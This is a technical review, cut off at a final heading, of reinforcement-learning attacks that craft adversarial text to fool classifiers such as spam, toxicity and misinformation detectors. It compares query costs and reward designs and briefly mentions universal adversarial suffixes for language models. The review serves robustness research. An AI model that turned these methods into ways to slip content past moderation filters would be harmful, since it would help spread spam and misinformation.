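# Reinforcement learning for generating adversarial text: from word-substitution policies to attackers that learn their victim

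## What is an adversarial text example, and what can an attacker learn?

An adversarial text example is a text altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it, even though its true label, the one a careful human reader would give it, hasn't changed. The model under attack, called the victim, is usually a text classifier, such as a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative or news items into credible and misleading. Researchers construct these examples mainly to test robustness, which is how accurate a classifier remains when someone tampers with its input.

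Most attacks of this kind are searches that try one change after another on a text until the victim's answer flips, then start over on the next text. Since about 2019, a smaller group of studies has used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. An attacker that learns from earlier texts might need fewer tries on new ones.

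*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) illustrates adversarial examples with an invented piece of misinformation, "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" Suppose a classifier correctly marks this sentence as misleading. If the classifier accepts the sentence after someone replaces "causes" with "provokes", or misspells it as "cuases", the altered sentence is an adversarial example. The paper's attacker, XARELLO, learns which changes of this sort work on a particular victim classifier.

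### The definition, and why text resists it

Write $f$ for the victim, $x$ for the original text and $x'$ for the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ask for two things at once:

$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

The function Sim returns a number between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. In practice, a neural network turns both sentences into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as the similarity. Neither condition includes the true label, so the formula relies on the assumption that a similar enough text keeps its label. Human judges do not always confirm this. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence meant for a gender classifier changes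 both the prediction and the correct label, so the attack is invalid however similar the two sentences are.

The idea came from image recognition, where the altered image is the original plus a perturbation, $x' = x + \Delta x$, and a norm keeps the perturbation small, $\|\Delta x\|_p < \epsilon$. With the $L_\infty$ norm, an attacker may alter every pixel as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount, and a person looking at the result notices nothing. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out two problems with applying this definition to text. Words are symbols, so there is no obvious way to add a small perturbation to them, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between two texts. Gao and colleagues use edit distance instead, the smallest number of editing operations that turn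 one text into the other.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that a reader can see every change to a text, so an attacker can't change all of it by an invisible amount, as is common with images. The standard method for finding changes is also harder to use on text. On an image, an attacker can use the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Words are discrete, so they can't be adjusted by small amounts. One workaround moves the vector that represents a word and then picks the nearest real word, but that word can be irrelevant to the sentence.

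The attacker must still choose a combination of replacements. If each of the five words in the orange-juice sentence has 20 possible replacements, the sentence already has $21^5$ versions, about 4.1 million counting the original, which is too many for any attacker to try.

### What the attacker sees and what it wants

How well an attacker can choose among those versions depends on what it can learn from the victim model. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels of access. A gradient-based, or white-box, attack needs the victim's weights to compute which words matter. A score-based attack gets only the victim's output, but the output includes probabilities ("misleading, 94%"), so the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. A decision-based attack gets only the label, and a blind attack uses no feedback. The last three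 are all black-box attacks.

An attacker who sees only the victim's labels, not its scores, can't tell whether a failed attempt came closer to changing the label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) gets round this by first finding a text that changes the label, then working back towards the original. The method picks 30% of the word positions at random and swaps in random synonyms, stopping as soon as the label changes. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong, in an order set by how similar each restoration makes the text to the original. The finer optimisation starts after this.

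Blind attacks take little effort but preserve meaning poorly. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) tested a blind paraphrasing system on BODEGA, a benchmark covering four misinformation-detection tasks. The system produced about a dozen rewrites per text and changed the victims' answers for 41% to 82% of the texts, depending on the task, but the average similarity in meaning never rose above 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. BODEGA itself gives attackers the victim's scores, its training data and a general description of its architecture. The paper calls this setting grey-box and defends it by arguing that platforms seldom publish their models but most end up building similar ones.

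Attacks also differ in their goals, and papers define the terms for these goals differently. For Gao and colleagues, an untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes, $f(x') \neq f(x)$, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim outputs one chosen label, $f(x') = t$. The two are equivalent on a task with two labels. BODEGA therefore uses "targeted" to describe which texts are attacked. Its targeted test includes only non-credible texts that the victim classified correctly, because those are the ones a propagandist would want to get through. Its untargeted test also includes credible texts and texts that the victim had already misclassified.

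### The standard search, step by step

TextFooler, the attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a good example of score-based search because later attacks copy much of it.

1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the victim, and records how far the victim's confidence in its original answer falls. If the deletion flips the label, the victim's gain in confidence in the new label counts too. Very common words such as "the" drop out of the ranking.
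2. Propose replacements for the top word. TextFooler takes up to 50 words whose vectors lie closest to it (cosine at least 0.7), then keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. Try each surviving candidate in the sentence. The attacker discards candidates that push sentence similarity below the threshold, and uses the victim's scores to compare the rest.
4. Keep what helps. If some candidates flip the label, the attacker picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the victim's confidence most, provided that one does lower it, and moves to the next word in the ranking.
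5. Give up when the ranking runs out.

This procedure cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB film reviews while changing about 6% of the words.

Other searches that recur in this literature change parts of the recipe. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and takes replacements from BERT's predictions for each position, so that the candidates suit the context. DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues, misspells the important words instead of replacing them with synonyms. It swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts characters, which often turns a familiar word into one missing from the victim's vocabulary.

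Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 variants of the text. For up to 20 generations, it makes new variants by combining words from the more successful ones, then mutates them. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking* uses particle-swarm search, which also keeps 60 variants but moves each one towards both its own best version so far and the best version found by any variant.

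In one run recorded in BODEGA, a BiLSTM (an older and much smaller kind of neural network than BERT) classified a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. BERT-ATTACK tested 26 reformulations. The successful one replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier labeled the new sentence "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty.

The software library *TextAttack* (2020) divides every such attack into four components: a goal, a transformation that proposes changes, constraints that reject bad ones, and a search method. Many reinforcement-learning attackers reuse the first three largely unchanged and replace the search method.

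### What searching costs

Each text sent to the victim, with the answer that comes back, is one query. Li and colleagues counted the average number of queries per text against BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News items | 43 | 213 | 357 | 3,495 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 273 | 743 | 6,137 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 454 | 1,134 | 6,493 |
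| Fake-news articles | 885 | 1,558 | 4,403 | 28,508 |

These counts come from a team comparing its own method with the others, and the genetic search ran on only 50 texts for the IMDB and fake-news rows. The pattern still makes sense. TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words before it changes anything. The genetic search uses queries to score each of its 60 variants in every generation, and more to compare candidate words in each mutation. Despite using more queries, it was less effective. The victim's accuracy was between 31% and 58% after the genetic attack, compared with 5% to 16% after BERT-ATTACK.

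Zang and colleagues justify the learning attacker in *Learning to Attack* by stating that a very recent score-based attack needs more than 2,000 queries on average for one adversarial example. They cite the particle-swarm search, which four of the same researchers had presented in 2020. That figure is somewhat doubtful. In their own experiments the swarm search averaged between 65 and 212 queries per text, although a ceiling of 1,000 queries (300 for a commercial service) cut off the long runs and lowered the averages. In BODEGA, which has no ceiling, the same attack with its default settings averaged from about 100 queries on single sentences to 330 on rumour threads. Perhaps uncapped runs with the full swarm do pass 2,000, but neither set of measurements shows it.

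Even without that figure, there is reason to save queries. The genetic search averaged between 846 and 2,605 queries across the BODEGA tasks. Among the attacks there that were guided by the victim's scores, DeepWordBug needed the fewest queries. It averaged 27 on propaganda sentences but succeeded on only 26% of them, while BERT-ATTACK used 76 and succeeded on 72%. Queries to a commercial service also take time and money. Zang and colleagues report about one second per query and about \$0.20 per hundred queries for the Microsoft sentiment service they attacked. At 400 queries per text, testing a thousand texts would take more than four and a half days and cost around \$800.

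Zang and colleagues blame the fixed rules. A greedy or genetic search follows the same procedure on every text and uses nothing that earlier texts revealed about the victim. If a classifier relies heavily on a few words, TextFooler identifies them again on each new text by deleting every word in turn.

### The search as a decision process

To learn from its tries, an attacker needs the search in a form where experience can add up. Reinforcement learning supplies one. Przybyła and colleagues describe the orange-juice attack in these terms:

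- The state is the text as it currently stands, together with the victim's verdict on the original.
- An action is a pair: which position to change, and which candidate to put there.
- The reward is 1 if the new text flips the verdict. Otherwise it is the fall in the victim's confidence in that verdict since the previous step, and it is negative if the confidence rose.
- An episode is one run of changes to one text. It ends with a flip or when the attacker has used up its allowance of steps, after which the text goes back to its original form.

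In their example episode, the attacker changes "causes" to "provokes", then "Drinking" to "Consuming", then "provokes" to "brings". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim initially gives a 90% probability that the sentence is misleading. The first change lowers this to 75%, the second lowers it to 60%, and the third flips the label. The attacker's rewards are then 0.15, 0.15 and 1.

The first change earned little by itself, yet it may have prepared the flip. Reinforcement learning credits it through the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

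$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value XARELLO uses, the first change has a return of $0.15 + 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.475$. With $\gamma = 0$, the return would be 0.15, and the learner would consider only the immediate reward, as a greedy search does. Nobody seems to know the right value for this problem. Przybyła and colleagues concede that the discount has no obvious meaning in a search for adversarial examples. They tried 0 and 0.5 and saw little difference.

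The reward is also a design choice. *Learning to Attack* bases the reward at each step on the fall in confidence since the original text, not since the previous step, so an early drop is rewarded again at every later step for as long as it lasts. All of these graded rewards depend on scores. If the victim returns only labels, a failed step gets the same fixed penalty however close it came to succeeding, so the attacker has far less information to learn from.

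### Two ways to learn from the rewards

Training an attacker with supervised learning would require a list of correct replacements, which nobody has. Reinforcement learning needs only rewards, and attackers in this field mostly use them in one of two ways.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the attacker's behaviour directly. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers behind it. The goal is to make the expected discounted reward of an episode, $J(\theta)$, as large as possible, by repeatedly taking a small step of size $\alpha$ uphill:

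$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t$$

The approximation on the right is an algorithm called REINFORCE. It plays out an episode, then makes each action taken more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. In the example, the update for "causes to provokes" has weight 0.475, and the update for the final, successful swap has weight 1. The gradient is that of the attacker's own policy, so the method doesn't require access to the victim's internals. The updates are noisy because one lucky episode rewards every action in it, including the useless ones, and it takes many episodes to distinguish those from the useful ones.

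Q-learning adjusts a prediction instead. The Q-function $Q(s, a)$ estimates the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking action from then on. After each real step, which yields a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the learner compares its estimate with a slightly better-informed one,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

and moves the first towards the second. If the step ended the episode, the target is just $r$. While it learns, the attacker usually takes the action with the highest estimate but now and then a random one, since otherwise it would never find out about changes it had underrated. Afterwards it can drop the random moves.

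TextFooler tests each candidate change by sending it to the victim, which takes one query per candidate. A good Q-function ranks every candidate at every position before the attacker sends anything, so the attacker spends a query only on the change it means to make. However, every step that trains the Q-function is also a query to some victim, so whether the attacker saves queries overall depends on how often it can reuse what it has learned. Probabilities attached to the words of one sentence are useless once that sentence is done. A network that reads any sentence can apply what it has learned to the next one, and a network trained on a single classifier's mistakes may be useful for as long as that classifier stays in service.

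## How can reinforcement learning decide which words to replace in one text?

*Learning to Attack*, by Zang and colleagues, replaces the fixed search rules with probabilities that change as the victim responds. It presents two versions, one for victims that return scores and one for victims that return only labels. The score-based version is very simple. Its policy consists of lists of probabilities that apply to only one sentence.

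### A separate policy for each sentence

For a sentence of $n$ words, a vector $p$ holds $n$ probabilities, one for each position the attacker could change next. Each word $i$ also has a vector $q_i$, which holds a probability for each possible substitute. All these vectors start uniform. If each word in the five-word orange-juice sentence had four substitutes, each position would start at 0.2 and each substitute at 0.25, so any particular change would start with a probability of 0.05.

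The attack then goes as follows:

1. Draw a position at random according to $p$.
2. Draw a substitute for the word at that position according to $q_i$.
3. Put the substitute into the current text, which gives $x_t$, and send $x_t$ to the victim. This takes one query.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, compute the reward, which is the fall in the victim's confidence in its original answer $y$ since the original text $x$:

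$$r_t = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_t)$$

5. Turn the rewards into returns and use REINFORCE to adjust the vectors, so that changes with high returns become more likely.

The probability of a complete action is the probability of its position times the probability of its substitute $k$. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi(a_t) = \log p_i + \log q_{i,k}$$

This lets REINFORCE update the two parts separately. Zang and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.2 for positions and 0.5 for substitutes. Because probabilities must add up to 1, raising one lowers the others.

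The split also lets the attacker learn something about changes it hasn't tried. Suppose replacing "causes" with "provokes" lowers the victim's confidence. The update raises the probability of choosing "provokes" and of choosing that position again, perhaps with a different substitute. But the vectors have no entries for combinations, so the attacker can't directly record that two replacements work only as a pair.

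Most of what the attack learns is probably which positions to change. Sentences in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences used in the experiments, average about 21 words. If we assume, for illustration, that each word has ten substitutes, an average sentence has 210 possible single-word changes. The attack averaged between 81 and 93 queries per sentence on this dataset, so it could not have tried even half of these changes, but it could have tried each position about four times.

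The abstract of *Learning to Attack* states that the model "can learn from attack history". In the score-based version, this history covers only one sentence. The entries of $p$ correspond to positions in that sentence, so they can't be reused for the next one, which gets new uniform vectors. The attacker therefore starts over on every text, like the greedy and genetic searches that Zang and colleagues criticise.

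### Which change gets the credit?

The reward compares each new text with the original, so it includes the effect of every earlier change. Suppose three replacements bring the total fall in confidence to 0.05, then 0.30, then 0.35, without flipping the label. With a discount factor of 0.4, the value that Zang and colleagues use, the returns are:

$$G_3 = 0.35$$
$$G_2 = 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.44$$
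$$G_1 = 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.44 = 0.226$$

The third change receives a return of 0.35, although it lowered the confidence by only 0.05. The second change, which did most of the work, receives only slightly more. XARELLO measures each fall from the previous text instead, and the same three changes would then have quite different returns:

| Change | Fall since the original text | Return from these falls | Fall since the previous text | Return from these falls |
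|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.226 | 0.05 | 0.158 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.440 | 0.25 | 0.270 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Measuring from the original text can even reward a replacement that weakens the attack. If the third replacement had reduced the total fall in the victim's confidence in its original answer from 0.30 to 0.20, its reward would still be 0.20, and REINFORCE would make that replacement more likely. If the reward were measured from the previous text, it would be −0.10.

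This is less damaging than it looks, at least in theory. Before the third change, the confidence had already fallen by 0.30, so any replacement the attacker might have drawn next would have started with that 0.30. A bonus that every possible action receives has no effect on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = 0$$

The undeserved credit would therefore cancel out over thousands of draws, but this attacker learns from only a few dozen draws on one sentence, so the credit adds noise to the updates. A useless change that happens to follow a very good one becomes more likely to be chosen again, and the attacker may not draw enough alternatives to correct the error.

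In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use a policy gradient and reward the fall in confidence since the original text, but they train one set of weights on many texts. During training, their attacker replaces words at several randomly chosen positions at once, so no step can get credit for an earlier one, but every replaced word gets the same reward, whether it helped or not. They also tried squashing the fall into a fixed range and giving it more weight when the victim started out confident, but neither alternative was consistently better.

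### How many queries does the score-based version save?

Zang and colleagues tested the score-based attack on three downloadable classifiers and on Microsoft's commercial sentiment service. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, classified SST-2 sentences as positive or negative. XLNet, another pretrained language model, sorted AG News items into four topics. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained with a better method, predicted whether one sentence follows from another. Before the attack, the three classifiers were between 89% and 95% accurate, while the Microsoft service was 72% accurate on SST-2.

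The comparison is sensible because the reinforcement-learning (RL) attacker ran once with each source of substitutes used by the three older searches. The genetic search takes words with nearby vectors, or embeddings. The greedy search PWWS takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. The swarm search takes words that share the same sememes, the basic units of meaning that the HowNet dictionary assigns to words. Every attack could change at most 25% of the words in a text, and the texts were 10 to 100 words long.

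| Substitutes | Search | ALBERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Microsoft service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Genetic | 366 | 640 | 228 | 28 |
| Embeddings | RL | 84 | 78 | 48 | 18 |
| Synonyms | PWWS | 101 | 173 | 86 | 100 |
| Synonyms | RL | 93 | 153 | 47 | 58 |
| Sememes | Swarm | 178 | 212 | 72 | 65 |
| Sememes | RL | 81 | 93 | 39 | 54 |

The RL attacker used fewer queries in all twelve comparisons, and Zang and colleagues report that it also had the highest success rates. The success rates matter because an attack that stops early without succeeding also uses few queries.

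The reduction in queries depends on which method the RL attacker is compared with. It needed less than a quarter as many queries as the genetic search on ALBERT and about an eighth as many on XLNet. Compared with PWWS, it needed only 9% fewer queries on ALBERT and 11% fewer on XLNet, but over 40% fewer on RoBERTa and the Microsoft service. PWWS is the more demanding test of whether learning helps, because the genetic search was already known to need many queries.

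The query ceiling may understate the RL attacker's advantage over the swarm search. *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) reports that the swarm search uses about 5,000 queries on SST-2, compared with the capped average of 178 in the table. If the higher figure is right, the ceiling excludes most of the queries the swarm would otherwise make, though the swarm's much lower averages in BODEGA leave that uncertain.

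The table also compares complete attacks, and the RL attacker differs from the others in more than its ability to learn. For example, it makes random changes from the first query, while a greedy search first uses queries to rank the words. The cleanest test of learning would be to run the same attacker with its probabilities frozen at their uniform starting values. The updates would explain the lower query count if this version needed nearly as many queries as the genetic search, whereas random sampling would explain it if this version needed about 84 on ALBERT.

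### What can the attacker learn from labels alone?

The score-based policy can't work in the same way on a victim that returns only labels, because every failed attempt gets a reward of −1. In an episode with three failed changes, the returns are −1.56, −1.4 and −1, whatever the changes were, and the first change gets the largest penalty only because it came first. With new uniform vectors, the attacker could learn to avoid what it had already tried, but little else, because the victim gives no informative answer until the success that ends the attack.

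Zang and colleagues solve this by training the policy in advance on a "virtual victim", a BERT classifier of their own whose scores they can see. This policy must work on sentences it hasn't met, so it needs a different form:

- Positions: a small neural network reads 768 numbers that represent a word, reduces them to 32, and then to a single score. The scores determine how likely the attacker is to choose each position. The network can score any word in any sentence.
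- Substitutes: the probabilities belong to words in the vocabulary instead of words in one sentence. "Causes" has the same list of substitute probabilities wherever it appears.

The attacker uses this policy on the real victim, where it sees only labels. In this version, the "attack history" extends beyond one sentence, but most of the useful history comes from attacks on a different model.

The score-based version doesn't start from a pre-trained policy. Zang and colleagues report in a footnote that such pre-training helped it only marginally. Perhaps scores on the sentence itself quickly provide whatever the policy had learned in advance. Weaknesses found in BERT may also be too general, or too specific to BERT, to add much once the real victim's scores are available. The footnote doesn't settle whether pre-training on the victim itself would have helped more, a possibility XARELLO later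 explores.

For the label-only test, Zang and colleagues adapted the genetic and swarm searches by replacing their score changes with a signal of success or failure. The fourth victim was MeaningCloud, a commercial sentiment service that replaced Microsoft's and was 73% accurate on SST-2.

| Substitutes | Search | ALBERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | MeaningCloud service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Genetic, labels only | 299 | 557 | 163 | 29.5 |
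| Embeddings | RL, labels only | 70 | 55 | 50 | 33.9 |
| Sememes | Swarm, labels only | 159 | 117 | 66 | 49.5 |
| Sememes | RL, labels only | 51 | 57 | 28 | 33.2 |

The commercial service is the exception to the pattern. With embedding substitutes, the RL attacker needed 33.9 queries on average, while the genetic search needed 29.5, the fewest of any attack on that service. One possible reason is that the service was easy to fool. The original genetic search keeps 60 variants per generation. If the adapted version did the same, an average of 29.5 means that more than half of its runs ended in fewer than 60 queries, which would have left little time for either method's strategy to matter. Another possible reason is that ALBERT and RoBERTa are close relatives of the BERT model used for pre-training, while the commercial service's design is unknown. However, the RL attacker kept a clear lead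 on the service with sememe substitutes, which counts somewhat against this second explanation.

The pre-trained attacker also benefits from its earlier training against BERT, while the adapted searches start without prior experience or the scores they were designed to use. The averages exclude the attacker's training queries because those went to the virtual victim. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit queries to the real victim, since the attacker can query its own BERT classifier without limit. However, the table measures the combined effect of reinforcement learning and prior experience.

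The RL attacker usually averaged fewer queries with labels alone than with scores, for example 70 instead of 84 on ALBERT with embeddings. Pre-training may explain some of this, but the genetic search, which had no pre-training, also dropped from 366 to 299. Lower averages can therefore come from something other than a better attacker, such as runs that end sooner without success.

Chen, Su and Wei also train their agent on a stand-in, as *Learning to Attack* does. They use a local model with the same architecture as the target because they consider it impractical to send the target thousands of training queries. When only labels are available and no candidate word flips the label, their agent continues with the version least similar to the original sentence. They reason that a larger change in meaning is more likely to lead to a flip. This rule needs no scores, but it works against the requirement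 that the text keep its meaning.

Other work avoids reinforcement learning altogether because feedback is scarce. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an attack that uses language models to rewrite claims to fool misinformation detectors, argues that learning algorithms need dense rewards and that each training step requires querying a service that may charge for queries and limit their rate. This is a strong objection to learning from the real victim's labels. It applies less to training on a local model, although the attacker then depends on the two models having similar weaknesses.

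There is also a way to learn from one text's labels without any pre-training, and it starts from the other side of the decision boundary. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, first make random synonym replacements until the label flips, as earlier label-only attacks do. From then on, the labels are informative, because a further change can either keep the wrong label or lose it. The attack counts how often a change at each position has gone along with a wrong label and turns the counts $f(j)$ into importance scores:

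$$A_j = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}$$

A position with two more recorded flips than another has about 7.4 times its score. LBA combines this score with measures of similarity and fluency to decide which candidates to query. It uses no reinforcement learning, and its counts cover only the current text. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) describes a similar technique in TextHacker, an attack that keeps a table of word importance and updates it from its own record of edits and flips.

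Guo and colleagues also test whether the counts help. In attacks on BERT with film-review sentences, 21.8% of the candidates that LBA accepted flipped the label when quality was the only criterion. Adding the position counts raised this to 28.8%. Earlier results on a single text can therefore guide a search even without scores, though the gain was modest and the attack needed a successful example before it could start counting.

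## Can one attack policy serve many texts?

An attacker can reuse what it learns from one text on another only if its parameters refer to something the two texts share. In the score-based version of *Learning to Attack*, the parameters refer to positions in a single sentence, so nothing carries over. In later attackers, they refer to frequent words, a language model's representation of each word, or patterns inside the victim.

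### One list of words for a whole corpus

Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021) attack a whole corpus of texts at once in *ReinforceBug*. Like Zang and colleagues, they object to attacks that start over on every text.

ReinforceBug first makes a list of important words. It takes the most frequent words in its training texts, deletes each one from the texts that contain it, and measures how much the victim's confidence changes. The importance of a word $w$ that occurs in $k$ texts is the average relative change:

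$$I_w = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|F(E_i) - F(E_i \setminus w)|}{F(E_i)}$$

Here $F(E_i)$ is the victim's confidence on text $E_i$, and $E_i \setminus w$ is the same text without the word $w$. Every word that scores above 0 goes on the list. This threshold is easy to pass because the formula counts any change in confidence, even an increase. Each pairing of a word and a text requires a query, much as in TextFooler's ranking, but ReinforceBug does this only for its training texts.

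The list of words is the state, so the policy never reads an individual text. An action consists of a word on the list, a kind of edit, and one of the replacements that the edit offers. There are 14 kinds of edit:

- Six change characters. They insert, drop, repeat or add a character, or swap one for a look-alike or for a character whose computer code differs by one bit.
- Three bring in other words. They replace the word with a synonym or with a word of similar spelling, or put a related word next to it.
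- Five convert currency symbols, numbers, weekdays and months into another form, such as "eight" into "8".

One action applies the edit to every text that contains the word, except those that the attacker has already turned into adversarial examples. The attacker does not edit web links or certain other items, including names in emails, because a spam message with a broken link no longer works. In each text, the attacker keeps the edit only if it lowers the victim's confidence.

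ReinforceBug learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that uses two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the expected reward, which serves as a baseline for judging the actual reward. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. Sabir and colleagues chose it because larger updates could make learning unstable in their very large state and action spaces. They add an action mask, which records which actions are currently allowed. Once the attacker has edited a word, the mask blocks further edits to it until the next episode. Training lasts only 30 episodes per victim, but each episode covers the whole corpus.

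The reward depends on how far the attack on each text has got. Before sending anything to the victim, the attacker discards versions with too many spelling or grammar errors, or with a similarity to the original of 0.60 or less. This also saves queries. For a text that still gets its correct label, the reward is the relative fall in confidence since the previous version:

$$\frac{c_{\text{previous}} - c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{previous}}}$$

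A fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 therefore earns 0.33. Once the confidence drops below a set threshold, the reward also includes the total fall since the original text and the similarity between the original and edited texts. Spelling errors, grammar errors and a high share of changed words reduce the reward. The attacker then divides the total reward by the number of texts it tried to change, so that an edit doesn't score well merely because its word is common. As a side effect, an edit that works in one text out of two can earn more than one that works in 100 texts out of 1,000.

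The trained policy is probably close to a table that gives the most effective edit for each frequent word. In emails, the words whose replacement affected the most texts included "click", "attached" and "thanks". In Yelp reviews, they included "like", "great" and "best". The policy mostly substituted synonyms or added words, and used misspellings less often.

### Does the list work on new texts?

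Sabir and colleagues attacked one victim for each of four tasks: classifying email spam, Twitter spam, toxic comments and the polarity of Yelp reviews. The victims were recurrent networks, including two BiLSTMs, with accuracies between about 90% and 98%. For each task, the team trained the policy on 70% of the victim's test set and tested it on the other 30%. The abstract describes the policy as "transferable on unseen datasets", but the experiment tests it only on new texts from the same sources, with the same task and the same victim.

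The success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | TextFooler, training texts | ReinforceBug, training texts | TextFooler, new texts | ReinforceBug, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 22.3 | 33.2 | 21.0 | 31.8 |
| Twitter spam | 12.7 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Toxic comments | 21.0 | 31.2 | 16.1 | 30.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 33.8 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 46.2 |

TextFooler starts from scratch on every text, so its results indicate whether the new texts were easier or harder to attack. The new Yelp texts were apparently easier, since both attacks did better on them. Averaged over the four tasks, ReinforceBug's success rate went from 29.7% to 30.2% and TextFooler's stayed at about 22%, so ReinforceBug's policy kept its lead on unseen texts.

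The exception is Twitter, where the lead shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 0.1. The policy can change only words on the list, and tweets in this dataset average 15 words, so many new ones may contain few words it can change. Sabir and colleagues acknowledge that words missing from the list could be a problem.

They also report that ReinforceBug is on average 10% more successful than TextFooler. By simple averages, its success rate was 7 percentage points higher on the training texts and 8 points higher on the new ones, or about a third higher in relative terms. TextBugger, an older attack that mixes misspellings with synonyms, succeeded much more often than either, on 48% of the new texts. However, its altered texts were on average only 62% similar to the originals, compared with 83% for ReinforceBug.

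It's hard to tell how much of ReinforceBug's lead over TextFooler comes from learning. TextFooler can only use synonyms, while ReinforceBug has 14 kinds of edit, which should help on tweets full of slang and misspellings. But ReinforceBug had to leave links alone, while TextFooler altered 99% of the links in the tweets. Testing a version of ReinforceBug that chose its edits at random would have settled the question, but the experiments don't include one.

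ReinforceBug's policy took between half and two-thirds as long as TextFooler on the new texts, for example 32 hours instead of 51 on the emails. Sabir and colleagues don't count queries, and running time is a poor guide to them because one action on a common word can require a query for every text that contains it.

### A universal policy instead of a universal text

Maimon and Rokach (2022), in *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers*, connect this kind of reuse to the older idea of a universal perturbation in image recognition, a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to almost any image. The usual equivalent for text is a fixed string attached to every input, which a reader can easily see doesn't belong.

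Reinforcement learning can find such strings too. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) describes a generator that attacks an entailment classifier, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. Without reading the first sentence, the generator learned to write second sentences around a particular hyphenated name, and the classifier often judged that these followed, whatever the first sentence was. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) uses PPO to train short endings that alter a language model's predictions.

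Maimon and Rokach's attacker, LUNATC, reuses a search policy across texts instead of a string. It learns from many texts how to choose among a fixed set of synonym replacements, then applies what it learned to new texts. Each text gets its own changes, so the result can still read naturally.

The published code includes attacks on BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, for film reviews, toxic Wikipedia comments and PubMed texts. For an entailment task, it includes attacks only on BERT. The settings for LUNATC include the usual parts of Q-learning with a neural network: a memory of past steps, a second copy of the network that the program updates only occasionally, and a rate of random moves that falls during training.

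LUNATC's comparisons are better matched than ReinforceBug's. Its code includes TextFooler and a version of the greedy search PWWS that uses the same replacements as TextFooler but orders them differently. It also includes a universal baseline that generalises from either attack without LUNATC's reinforcement learning. Comparing LUNATC with this baseline can show whether a shared policy needs reinforcement learning or whether pooling the results of ordinary searches would be enough.

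Maimon and Rokach report that LUNATC generalises from as few as 500 training texts, and they conclude that universal adversarial patterns exist in text. Training on so few texts still takes many episodes. The code runs 25,000 episodes with 500 texts, an average of 50 per text, and 50,000 episodes with 50,000 texts, or one per text.

Training on 500 texts would take 25,000 queries even at one query per episode, unless the program stores answers and reuses them. BERT-ATTACK averaged 454 queries on an IMDB review, so 25,000 queries would be enough to search about 55 reviews from scratch. At ten queries per episode, training would take as many queries as searching about 550 reviews. An attacker with a few dozen texts would do better to search each one separately, while someone testing a classifier on tens of thousands could easily make up for the queries used in training.

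### A policy that reads each text

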